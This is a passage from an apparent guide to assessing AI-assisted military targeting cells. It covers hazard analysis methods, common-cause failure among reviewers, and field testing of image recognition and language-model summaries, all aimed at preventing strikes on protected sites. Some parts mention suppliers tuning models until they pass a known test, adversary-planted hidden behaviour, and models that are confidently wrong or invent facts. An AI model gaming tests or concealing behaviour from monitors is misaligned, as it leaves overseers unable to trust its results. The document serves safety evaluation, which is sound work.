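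Leveson and Thomas suggest that management, regulators or customers may define the losses. In a targeting cell, the people who live near the targets have the largest stake but take no part in the discussion, so a lawyer or a specialist in civilian harm has to represent them. If the list of losses included only harm to friendly troops, the rest of the analysis would mostly produce reasons to approve strikes faster.

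A hazard is a state of the whole system, people included, that can lead to a loss. The cell has two main ones:

- **H1:** the approved strike list contains a protected site.
- **H2:** an urgent, lawful target is missing from the approved list.

H1 does not always lead to deaths, since a school may be empty when the missile lands. But the headquarters can control its own list, though not when the pupils go home. "The database is out of date" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is only one possible cause. An assessor who started there might overlook others, such as a reviewer who reads a correct label but presses the wrong button.

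Reversing a hazard gives a rule the system must satisfy. Here, the rule is that the approved list must not contain a protected site. Leveson and Thomas recommend a second kind of rule for when the first one fails. In this case, if a protected site does get onto the list, someone must notice before launch. In the imagined cell, nobody has that job once the commander has signed.

### Who controls and who informs

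The assessor then draws a diagram of the cell, with authority running downwards and information running upwards. The commander is at the top and sets priorities. The chief of the cell assigns the work, and the reviewers pass, reject or hold recommendations. The software is below the reviewers because they can overrule it, although it determines the order in which they see things. The lawyer can advise the commander to remove a site but cannot remove it directly. Next to each person, the assessor writes what that person must believe to decide well and where that belief comes from.

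An arrow on this diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone uses it or obeys what comes through it. Newcomers to the method often worry about whether to classify something like the software's ranking as control or as information. According to Leveson and Thomas, a wrong choice rarely affects the results, because a problem missed under one heading is usually found under the other.

Drawing the diagram can expose flaws. In the cell, no arrow runs from the reviewers to the agency that maintains the database. A reviewer who recognises a school behind the label "barracks" can reject the recommendation, but the label stays in the database, and the next day the software may recommend the same building to another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting the school. If a different reviewer sees it each day for a week, the chance that all seven spot it is 0.9⁷, or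 about 48%, so the school is more likely than not to get past at least one of them.

The diagram also shows that reports of strike damage go to the commander but not to the reviewers. The reviewers never learn which of their decisions were wrong, so experience does little to improve their judgement.

### Unsafe actions and the scenarios behind them

For each action on the diagram, the assessor considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. Someone may fail to take the action, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The fourth applies only to actions that last, such as a hold that continues until someone lifts it, and not to single-click actions such as rejecting a recommendation.

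| Category | Unsafe action in the cell | A scenario that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A reviewer does not reject a recommendation when the building is a school (H1) | The label reads "barracks", and the image on the screen is older than the school |
| Wrongly given | A reviewer rejects a recommendation when the object is a missile launcher about to fire (H2) | The summary omits dates, so the reviewer takes last week's report of an empty field as current |
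| Badly timed | A reviewer rejects a school after the commander has approved the list (H1) | The chief of the cell sends undecided entries upwards at 18:00 to meet a deadline |
| Wrong duration | A hold on a suspected clinic ends before a new image arrives (H1) | Holds expire when the shift changes, and the next reviewer sees an ordinary entry |

The middle column describes the true situation, and any mistaken belief goes in the right-hand column. Separating them makes it easier to find different causes of the same mistake. A reviewer might fail to reject a school as a target because it is mislabeled, or because they know it is a school but wrongly believe that everyone has left. An unsafe action stays in the table even if a later check might catch it, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the lawyer is busy or also misled. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete,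 but the assessor still has to think of the situations in which each one matters.

A scenario is incomplete without the reason the person had the wrong belief. The information may have been wrong, late or never collected, or the person may have misread or ignored correct information. The remedy depends on the cause. Training will not help a reviewer whose only image is three years old, and a newer image can help only if the reviewer opens it.

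Some scenarios start with a correct decision that nobody carries out. A reviewer rejects the school, for example, but the strike planners are using a copy of the list they exported an hour earlier. A test of the reviewers' accuracy would count this as a success.

### Two older methods

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works up from the parts, listing each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole system. An entry for the cell might be an image feed that delivers a picture more than a month old. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

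This ranking helps a team sort through hundreds of faults, but it can rank a rare disaster too low. On scales of one to five, a fault that puts a school on the strike list might score 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 25. A screen that freezes several times a shift might score 2, 5 and 3, for a product of 30, so the team would fix the screen first. An assessor who uses FMEA should therefore review the most severe failures separately, whatever their overall scores.

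A fault tree works downwards from one known disaster, joining its possible causes with "and" and "or". For a school to reach the approved list, the software must recommend it, and the reviewer, the lawyer and the commander must each fail to stop it. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of events that would cause the disaster. These sets show how many things have to go wrong, but only for disasters the analyst has already thought of.

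Leveson and Thomas argue that both methods look for failures and so can miss accidents in which everything works as specified. That fairly describes how engineers usually apply them, but teams can use them more broadly. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) analysed failure modes in AI aids for air and missile defence, including operators who distrust the computer and models trained on old or faulty data. A team has to think of including people in an FMEA, whereas an STPA diagram includes them from the start.

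### How the methods compare

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods with 21 students in three groups. Each group used each method once, on train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With STPA, groups found an average of 44% of the safety requirements in the pooled results, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. STPA took the longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it still found slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA.

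The experiment favours STPA, but it was small and the analysts were beginners. The pooled total contains only what the students found, so a hazard that every group missed doesn't count against any method. The scoring may also have contributed to STPA's lead in the variety of requirements, because some of the categories came from Leveson's own book. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

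*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer et al., 2017) reports a more even result for a car's collision-avoidance system. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found nine more and FMEA alone found eight. A team using only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 known hazards. STPA explained the causes in more detail, while only FMEA ranked the risks. Neither method found any hazard from human error, probably because the car system needs little human input. The result is therefore limited evidence about a cell of 20 reviewers.

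Reviews from the nuclear industry also support combining methods. Teikari, writing for the Finnish research centre VTT, noted that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods missed. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), researchers from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, compared six approaches and concluded that none was sufficient on its own.

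These analyses take time to learn and to carry out. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says proficiency requires about 40 hours of hands-on training. FMEA is easier to learn, but staff still need time to do it. In the children's hospital study *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics over six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time. A headquarters at war is unlikely to have more time, so the analysis should be done before the system enters service.

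For the imagined cell, STPA is the best place to start, because most of the cell's dangers come from interactions between people and software that are each working as intended. A fault tree for H1 would then show how many safeguards really stand between a wrong label and a strike. FMEA is most useful for the equipment, such as image feeds and communication links.

### Three checks on one record

The fault tree for H1 looks reassuring because three people have to miss the same error. Suppose the reviewer, the lawyer and the commander each miss 10% of the protected sites that reach them, and their mistakes are independent. All three would then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the sites, so one of every 1,000 protected sites that the software wrongly recommends would end up on the strike list.

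Now suppose that all three rely on the database label. They catch every protected site with a correct label, but 10% of the labels are outdated. Whenever the reviewer misses a site, the lawyer and the commander miss it too, so 100 of the 1,000 sites end up on the list. Each person is as accurate as before, but the system misses a hundred times as many sites. This is a common-cause failure, and on the fault tree it reduces three events to one. At Minab, too, repeated checks relied on one faulty record.

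Most real cells probably lie between these extremes. If each person still misses 10% of sites, but only a fifth of those misses come from the shared record, all three miss the 2% of sites whose label is outdated. Each also misses about 8% of the remaining sites through separate lapses, and all three miss the same site this way about 0.05% of the time. In total, all three miss about 2.05% of sites, roughly twenty times the figure for independent checks. Adding a fourth person who reads the same label would lower this only to about 2.00%, whereas correcting the records would lower it to about 0.05%.

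Using several databases does not guarantee that they are independent either. The American forces that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply and procurement directorate. According to a CIA statement, the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the national mapping agency and US European Command all lacked the embassy's correct location. Someone who had visited the embassy would have been a better check than a fourth database, but according to *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, nobody consulted anyone who might have recognised the building.

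For every check, the assessor should therefore record what the person looks at and whether they would notice if the label were wrong. A lawyer who reads the label and the summary probably would not. A new image or a local business directory might reveal the school. Shared software causes the same problem. According to the NRC minutes, it makes common-cause failure more likely in systems that run in parallel. If the reviewer and the lawyer read the same language model's summary, an omission from it can mislead both.

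### Gaps between people

Other weaknesses on the map concern responsibility, starting with unclear authority. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (Tenet, 1999), the agency's director told Congress that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting. In the imagined cell, the reviewer and the lawyer may both doubt a building but assume that the other will raise it. Letting several people stop a strike makes it faster to stop one, but it also makes this assumption easier. The assessor can ask each of them separately who may take a site off the list at three in the morning. If their answers differ, authority in the cell is unclear, which no software test would reveal.

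Optional steps are another weak point. Reviewers in the cell may request a new image but do not have to. They might request one for every doubtful building on a quiet day but for none on a busy day, when the cell needs the step most. The map should therefore record how often reviewers request images under pressure. An assessor should not count the step as a safeguard merely because it appears in the manual.

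Caveats also tend to get lost when work passes from one person to the next. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story, follows an analyst who cannot read a local dialect and has to trust a machine translation. The analyst has three minutes to review a man's risk score, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The software then generates a report, and the command quickly signs off. Airwars is critical of military AI and wrote the story as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, because someone who reads "confirmed" in a report can't tell how little the analyst checked.

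To find such losses, the assessor can follow one doubtful case through every handover and compare the wording. An image analyst might write "possibly a school, image unclear". The language model might shorten this to "use of building unconfirmed", and the strike list might show only "barracks, 87%". Each version is easier to use than the last, but the commander sees no sign of the analyst's doubt.

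The most serious gap in the cell is that nobody has the job of correcting the database. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that two months before the embassy bombing, Tenet warned in a secret document that databases should be ready for daily use, not updated only when a crisis came. But a general warning does not give anyone the duty to correct an entry, access to the database or a deadline, and a correction needs all three. In the cell, a rejected recommendation could automatically create a correction request, and the software could withhold the building from its recommendations until the agency had answered.

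This gap is easy to leave off the map. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing a system's boundary around the parts its designers can control. A headquarters that followed this advice would leave out the agency that maintains the database and treat outdated labels as something it had to accept. The assessment therefore needs a sponsor with authority over both organisations.

### The procedure on paper and the procedure in use

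A map copied from the manual can easily be wrong, because staff may not work the way the manual describes. The cell's manual might require reviewers to examine a recent image for every recommendation, but they might do so only when the confidence score is below 80%. One sergeant might also keep a private spreadsheet of local schools and check every building against it. An assessor who relied on the manual would count on an image check that rarely happens and would miss the sergeant's check, which may be saving lives. The spreadsheet would also be lost when the sergeant moved to another post.

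Interviews work best when they concern real cases. An assessor can ask a reviewer to open the last recommendation they put on hold and explain, screen by screen, what they did. This is more useful than asking how the process works, because reviewers will often answer that by reciting the manual. It also helps to ask what they do when something goes wrong, such as when the image won't load. The assessor should talk to junior staff without their chief in the room, because few people will admit to a shortcut in front of the person who forbade it.

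Observation can reveal habits that people no longer notice. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the work of two hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics by comparing the process each team had mapped with observations of the work itself. In the cell, the most useful times to watch would be a night shift, a change of shift and a day with a backlog. People may follow the rules more closely when someone is watching, so the assessor should also examine computer logs from earlier weeks, which may show whether reviewers opened the images.

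A difference between the manual and the practice is not always a fault. Reviewers may have dropped a step because it never caught an error, or added one after a near miss. The assessor needs to find out why before recommending that staff return to the manual. The software's designers should also see the map, since they may know of functions that the staff have misunderstood. The map needs a date, because a new language model or a reorganised shift can make it wrong within weeks.

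### Matching the software to the task

A good map shows where the AI is used but not whether that type of AI suits the task. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for assessing this, developed for the US Air Force by RAND, a research organisation. The analyst rates the task and then the software, compares the ratings, chooses measures of success and tests the most promising candidates.

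The analyst rates a task from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics:

- the pace of operations and how quickly conditions change
- the complexity of the problem and how far it resists division into simpler parts
- the shortage of data, the amount of noise and the unpredictability of an action's results
- the vagueness of the goals, the incompleteness of the information and the size of the risks and benefits

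The software is rated on eight capabilities: computational efficiency, the ability to learn from little data, soundness (giving only valid solutions), optimality (finding the best solution), robustness in unexpected conditions, learning from experience, explainability, and assuredness (an expert can establish that the system works as intended).

To connect the two lists, Walsh and colleagues invited 50 experts to an online panel. The experts used a scale from one to nine to rate how important each capability was for each characteristic, for a total of 80 pairs. They then saw one another's ratings, discussed them, and rated the pairs again. The panel judged the capability extremely important in 36 of the pairs. It judged robustness extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven.

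The analyst multiplies the task's rating by the software's rating for each of those 36 pairs, then adds up the results. Walsh and colleagues tried this on chess. An older search technique scored 85, while AlphaZero, a far stronger player, scored only 33 because nobody can easily explain its moves or verify how it works. They consider this reasonable because the method assesses fitness for real work rather than strength at games. The example also shows that when scores are added up, high marks for speed can make up for having no assuredness at all, so an assessor should read the separate ratings before the total.

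Walsh and colleagues also compared ten games and test environments with ten real command tasks. The typical game had two or three of the difficult characteristics, while the typical command task had nine, so success at a game is weak evidence that software will work well in a headquarters. The ratings can't replace the map, because they predate headquarters' adoption of language models and cover only the software, not the people who use it.

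The method would rate the imagined cell high for risk, for incomplete information and for a changing environment, since buildings acquire new uses during a war. The cell therefore needs robustness on all three counts, and the size of the risks means it also needs assuredness. The four learning systems that Walsh and colleagues examined each scored zero for assuredness, and none scored above two for robustness. The cell's image recogniser and language model also learned from data, so the assessor should not assume that they do better without testing them under the cell's operating conditions.

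## Testing recognition models under field conditions

The software in the imagined cell relies on a model that detects and classifies objects in images. Any accuracy figure a supplier advertises for such a model, such as 95%, depends on which images the supplier chose. An assessor has to find out how often the model correctly identifies the objects the cell deals with, in the places and weather where the cell encounters them.

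### How a model produces a label and a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A recognition model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable values called weights. For each patch of the image that might contain an object, it produces a box and a raw number for every class of object on its list. Many models then use a formula called softmax to convert the raw numbers into shares that add up to 100%. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

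Suppose a model has only three classes and gives a vehicle scores of 4 for "missile launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "missile launcher" gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or 94%. The shares must add up to 100% even if the vehicle is a combine harvester and all three labels are wrong. A harvester that looks more like a launcher than like a lorry or a bus can therefore also get 94% for "missile launcher". This percentage compares the available labels with one another and is not by itself the probability that the chosen label is right. Some detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high one.

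Training tends to worsen overconfidence in recognition models. It adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct label, and often continues to do so after the model already labels the training images correctly. The model can then give very high scores even where it is often wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

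The software usually displays only boxes that score above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false alarms, so an accuracy figure means little without the threshold that produced it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that potential targets in Maven appear in yellow boxes and that analysts validate the labels. Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) also describes blue boxes, which mark schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A reviewer could easily take the lack of a blue box as a sign that a building is not a school, when the system may just not have identified it as one.

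### When field conditions differ from the training images

A model learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, including features unrelated to the object. If every tank in those images stood on sand, the sand may contribute to the model's score for "tank". This is why a model that worked well in one setting can fail under distribution shift, when the images it receives differ from those it was trained on.

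Project Maven's early training video came mostly from drones over the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that the models' accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, the models failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

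Camera angle also affects recognition. A satellite looking straight down sees a vehicle's roof, while a low-flying drone sees its side, so a model trained on one view may perform poorly on the other. New or modified equipment causes a similar problem. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, notes that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as an enemy modifies its vehicles. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for US forces.

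Civilian objects that resemble military ones are especially dangerous for the cell. From above, a fuel tanker can look like a missile transporter, and a school in a former barracks still looks like a barracks. Better weather or image quality would not solve the second problem, because the building's shape does not reveal its present use.

Some shifts are sudden, as when a unit deploys to another continent. The National Academies warn that others are gradual and slowly degrade a model's performance. Test results from June may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model performs in January, even if the cell has not moved.

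### What the Maven figures measured

Many articles about Maven say that it is right about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30% in bad conditions. The figures come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024. According to the podcast, the first two are for identifying a tank, and the human figure is for people at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that served as Maven's main test bed. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% in snow or cloud, or when it was searching for a new type of object.

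By March 2026 the claim had broadened from tanks, the subject of the podcast's figures, to "objects" in general. The Air Force Times article describes 60% as Maven's overall accuracy and attributes the figures to Pentagon data, whereas the podcast attributes the lowest figure to unnamed experts. The podcast does not report how many images the test used, how long people had to look at them, or whether the people and the software examined the same images. It is also unclear whether "correctly identify" accounted for false alarms. The figures are good evidence that Maven struggled with tanks in early 2024, but they do not establish a general gap of 24 percentage points between humans and software.

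The human figure is particularly hard to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more territory than people can and then pass its findings to them. This argument has some merit. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a region and analysts had time to examine only a tenth of it, they would find 84 at their reported accuracy, while software that covered the whole region would find 600. However, analysts would have to spend some of their time on the software's false alarms.

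No comparable figure for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, reported that the time lag in running Maven's models had improved by 80% in a year. He called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants vital, but said the best way to judge a year's progress was "to measure how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process new images. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure.

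The evidence on how well models recognise particular objects is mixed. In Ukraine, detection scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had suppliers retrain the models. From 2023, the Pentagon also gathered many images of Chinese ships. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the resulting models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a vessel with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking.

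Pierson argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions, rather than technology, hold back its use. That may be right for detecting changes over wide areas or finding familiar objects in familiar terrain. But the failures in the Philippines and Ukraine show that a model that works in one place may not work in another, and Pierson also wants targeting models to be validated across sensors, conditions and time. The 2024 figures are too old to describe today's Maven, and the later reports of progress are too vague to replace them, so a headquarters has to measure the performance of the version it uses.

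The cell needs to field-test even accredited models. NGA (2024) announced a pilot scheme that evaluates how a program develops and tests its models, and by May 2025 it had accredited two, one of them for Maven. Accreditation gives some assurance that the developers worked carefully, but it does not measure how many schools the model would flag in the cell's own area.

### Building a test for each condition

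NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". To test such a claim, an assessor first has to specify the objects, region, season and sensor. In the imagined cell, the recogniser might have to find launchers and barracks in satellite and drone images of a coastal plain and mountains, through a winter with frequent snow.

Four types of weather, three types of terrain, three camera angles and two sensors make 72 combinations, and few headquarters could collect enough images to test them all. The assessor should start with the most common combinations and those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as buildings in towns. The cell can then treat any untested combination as unknown, instead of assuming that the model's average accuracy applies.

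Each test set needs images whose contents someone has confirmed independently. For vehicles, the force can photograph its own or captured equipment from the relevant angles. For buildings, the assessor can use ground visits, local directories or several years of imagery. The sets also need negative examples, or images without the target, which Pierson writes often matter as much as positive detections. The most useful negative examples show things the model could plausibly mistake for the target, such as buses, harvesters and walled schools, because a set padded with empty fields would make the false-alarm rate look low.

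The fewer images a test uses, the less precisely it measures the detection rate. If a model finds nine of ten launchers in snow, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to over 99%. If it finds 90 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82% to 95%. The assessor should report the range along with the rate, particularly for rare conditions.

Testers should also report results separately for each condition. Suppose a model gets 92% of 900 clear-weather images right, but only 30% of 100 images with snow. Its overall accuracy is 86%. In a month when half the images show snow, it would be right only 61% of the time. Probasco and colleagues recommend telling users where a system performs well and where it performs poorly. The cell could go further and switch off the model's flags in snow, or request a second image of every flagged building.

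A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. According to Bloomberg, the Maven platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months while the United States was helping Ukraine. Whitworth said that one NGA tool can train a model for a unit's needs in hours or days, which used to take months. That speed would have been valuable in the first weeks in Ukraine, but retraining a model to handle snow can make it worse at something else. The cell therefore needs a fixed set of images for testing each new version before anyone uses it.

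### Why most flags can be wrong

The base-rate problem from the Patriot example applies to buildings too. Suppose an area has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A model finds 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the non-military ones. It flags 90 military buildings and 495 others (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right.

If the cell's 1,000 daily recommendations came straight from this model, about 154 would be military buildings. Each reviewer would see roughly eight among 50 recommendations. The proportion depends heavily on the base rate:

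| Military buildings among 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The bottom row shows how a supplier can truthfully report that 95% of a model's flags are correct. Test sets often contain about as many targets as other objects, because this makes training and testing easier. In a real town, only one in seven of the same model's flags might be correct. If 100 of the town's 10,000 buildings were military, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other buildings for 90% of its flags to be correct.

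The base rate also changes during a war. If the force destroys 80 of the 100 military buildings, the model will find about 18 of the remaining 20 but may still flag the same 495 civilian ones. Only 3.5% of its flags would then be correct, even with the same model and weather. Keeping a record of buildings that reviewers have cleared would help, as long as someone checks whether a building's use has changed since.

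A larger share of a model's detections may be correct at sea. Manson told Bateman that some in the US military would accept less accurate models in a Pacific war, arguing that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared combat area. Nearly everything left would then be hostile, so even a crude detector would mostly be right. The argument is weak because it assumes the civilian ships have left, and the model's performance on warships provides no evidence of that.

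A second sensor can raise the share of correct flags. If a radar model with the same error rates checked the 585 flagged buildings, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would confirm 81 military buildings and about 25 others. About 77% of the confirmed flags would be right, but the check would miss nine more military buildings. A school in a former barracks may have the same shape on radar as in a photograph, however, so the two models could easily make the same mistake. The assessor has to test the models together to find out whether their mistakes are independent.

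Base rates may also help explain two different accounts of Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may be different measures or come from different places. In the example with 10,000 buildings, the model classifies 95% of all buildings correctly, yet 85% of its flags are false. Kraus also reports that during one raid the software detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, so a detector with many false alarms can still be useful if people have time to check its flags.

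### Checking scores and the limits of competence

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the flags with a score of 80% are correct. To check this, the assessor groups the test results by score and counts the correct ones in each group. If only 240 of 400 flags with scores around 90% are correct, reviewers should read a score of 90% as about 60%. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gave every building in the example a 1% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish military buildings from civilian ones.

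A calibrated score can become misleading when the base rate changes. Suppose half the buildings in a test set are military, and flags with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. A score of 90% then raises the odds that a building is military from even to 9 to 1, a factor of nine. In an area where 1% of buildings are military, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by nine gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. This assumes that buildings of each kind look the same in both places. If they don't, the probability could be higher or lower.

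Engineers can correct a model's confidence scores for a new base rate, but in wartime the base rate is itself an estimate. It may be more useful to show reviewers the model's record, for example that 22 of its last 100 flags in snow were correct. Pierson notes that there is little doctrine on handling confidence scores, so two reviewers may well take "87%" to justify different actions.

The assessor also has to test whether the model gives any warning when an image is unlike its training data. The National Academies write that AI models cannot detect this robustly. The assessor can mix familiar images with images of snow, unknown vehicles and scenes shot through a dirty lens, and see whether the scores fall or a separate monitoring program raises an alert. To check that such a monitor works, the National Academies suggest making a model fail on purpose. They propose this for hidden behaviour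 planted by an adversary, but it would also work for fog. The test should also count false warnings on ordinary images, because reviewers will soon ignore a monitor that raises an alert every few minutes.

### The age and origin of the data

A model can correctly identify a building in an image but be wrong about what the building is now if the image, like the Minab record, is years out of date. Accuracy tests miss this error when they compare the model's output with the image instead of the building's current state.

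To test for outdated data, the assessor can draw 200 recent recommendations and record the date of every image and database entry behind them. Each type of target needs its own age limit, because a mobile launcher can leave within minutes while a building may keep the same use for decades. The assessor can then obtain new images for part of the sample and count how many recommendations no longer hold.

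The recommendation should include the date and source of each item it rests on. If it shows only one date, a ten-year-old label may look current because it appears beside yesterday's image. The assessor can time how long reviewers take to find the age of the oldest item. Dates and sources are easy to lose in a large system. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

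Labels in the training data need a separate check. Maven's team at first relied on volunteers from the armed services, whom Manson described to The Wire China as inconsistent and sometimes so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success, and Manson said that problems remain. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported an expected ceiling of more than $700 million for a single NGA labelling contract.

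An assessor can have two experienced analysts independently relabel a random sample and compare their answers with each other and with the original labels. The analysts' disagreements show which classes are hard to tell apart, but they can agree and still be wrong. If they and the original labelers all mistake a certain bus for a launcher, a model that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. Some of the labels therefore need to be checked against sources other than the imagery. Any errors found may be hard to fix because, as Pierson notes, classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain their models.

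### How a test can give too good a result

The simplest way for a test to overstate a model's accuracy in the field is to use easy images. Suppliers tend to have more clear, centred pictures than blurred ones with half a vehicle behind a tree, and a test set built from what is available will have the same mix. The assessor can compare the test images with a random week of the cell's own feed, checking resolution, weather and object size. If they differ much, the test result is a poor guide to how well the model will work for the cell.

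Leakage occurs when information from the test images has influenced the training, and it is harder to notice. Two frames taken a second apart from the same drone video are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can score well by memorising. The same applies to two photographs of one building. Dividing the data by place and date rather than by image avoids this, because the test then uses towns and weeks that are absent from the training data. Suppliers can also cause leakage by repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes a test they know, even if they never train on the test images. The assessor should therefore keep at least one test set that the supplier never receives.

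Overall accuracy can hide failures in rare classes. Suppose a test contains 20 schools among 1,000 buildings, and the model classifies 955 of the other 980 correctly but only five of the schools. Its overall accuracy is 96%, though it misses 15 of the 20 schools. In the earlier example, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the buildings correctly, and would score higher on accuracy than the model that finds 90 of the 100 military ones.

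The cell should therefore set a separate minimum recognition rate for each class in which an error could kill civilians, and collect enough examples to test it. Thirty schools are too few, because a model that recognised all of them could still miss nearly one school in ten.

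## Testing language models that summarise, plan and advise

The language model in the imagined cell writes a short summary of the intelligence behind each recommendation. These summaries are harder to assess than an image recogniser's label for a building, which an assessor can mark right or wrong. A summary can mislead a reviewer by leaving out one date, even if every sentence in it is true. A headquarters may also have a language model draft courses of action or advise on a crisis, tasks where experts often disagree about what good advice would be.

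Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further towards answers that people rate highly or that score well on set tasks. Nothing in this process guarantees that a sentence matches the intelligence report it is supposed to describe.

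### Invented and missing facts

A model can invent a fact by filling a gap in the evidence with a likely continuation. Descriptions of barracks usually mention guards, so a summary may mention guards at a barracks even though none of the reports on that building do. A model can also omit important details, because it has learned what to cut largely from writing for general readers. Such readers rarely need the date of a satellite pass or the word "possibly" in front of "a school", so the model may leave these out.

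To measure omissions and inventions, the assessor can collect 300 bundles of reports from the cell's past work. Before anyone sees a summary, experienced analysts mark the facts in each bundle that could change a reviewer's decision, such as the age of the oldest report or a nearby protected site. Checkers then compare each summary with its bundle. The omission rate is the share of marked facts missing from the summaries, and the invention rate is the share of summary statements that no report supports. The assessor needs to report the two rates separately, because a summary with no inventions can still omit nearly everything.

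Small omission rates add up. If each bundle contains five critical facts and the model keeps each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, then 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the summaries will contain all five. On a day with 1,000 recommendations, about 96 summaries would lack at least one critical fact, or about five per reviewer. Invented facts are probably rarer, so measuring their rate takes more work. If the checkers find none in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be about 1%, or ten summaries a day.

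The assessor can also make the bundles harder. One variation moves the only report that contradicts the others from the beginning to the middle and then to the end, to see whether the summary mentions it in each position. Another replaces "analysts found no school nearby" with "nobody has checked for schools nearby". A summary that treats these two statements alike would give a reviewer false reassurance when nobody has checked.

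### Different answers to the same question

Most language model software picks each token partly at random, favouring the likelier ones. A different word near the start of a plan can change the rest of it, so the same question can produce two different plans. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the likeliest token, but a small change in the question's wording still changes the probabilities.

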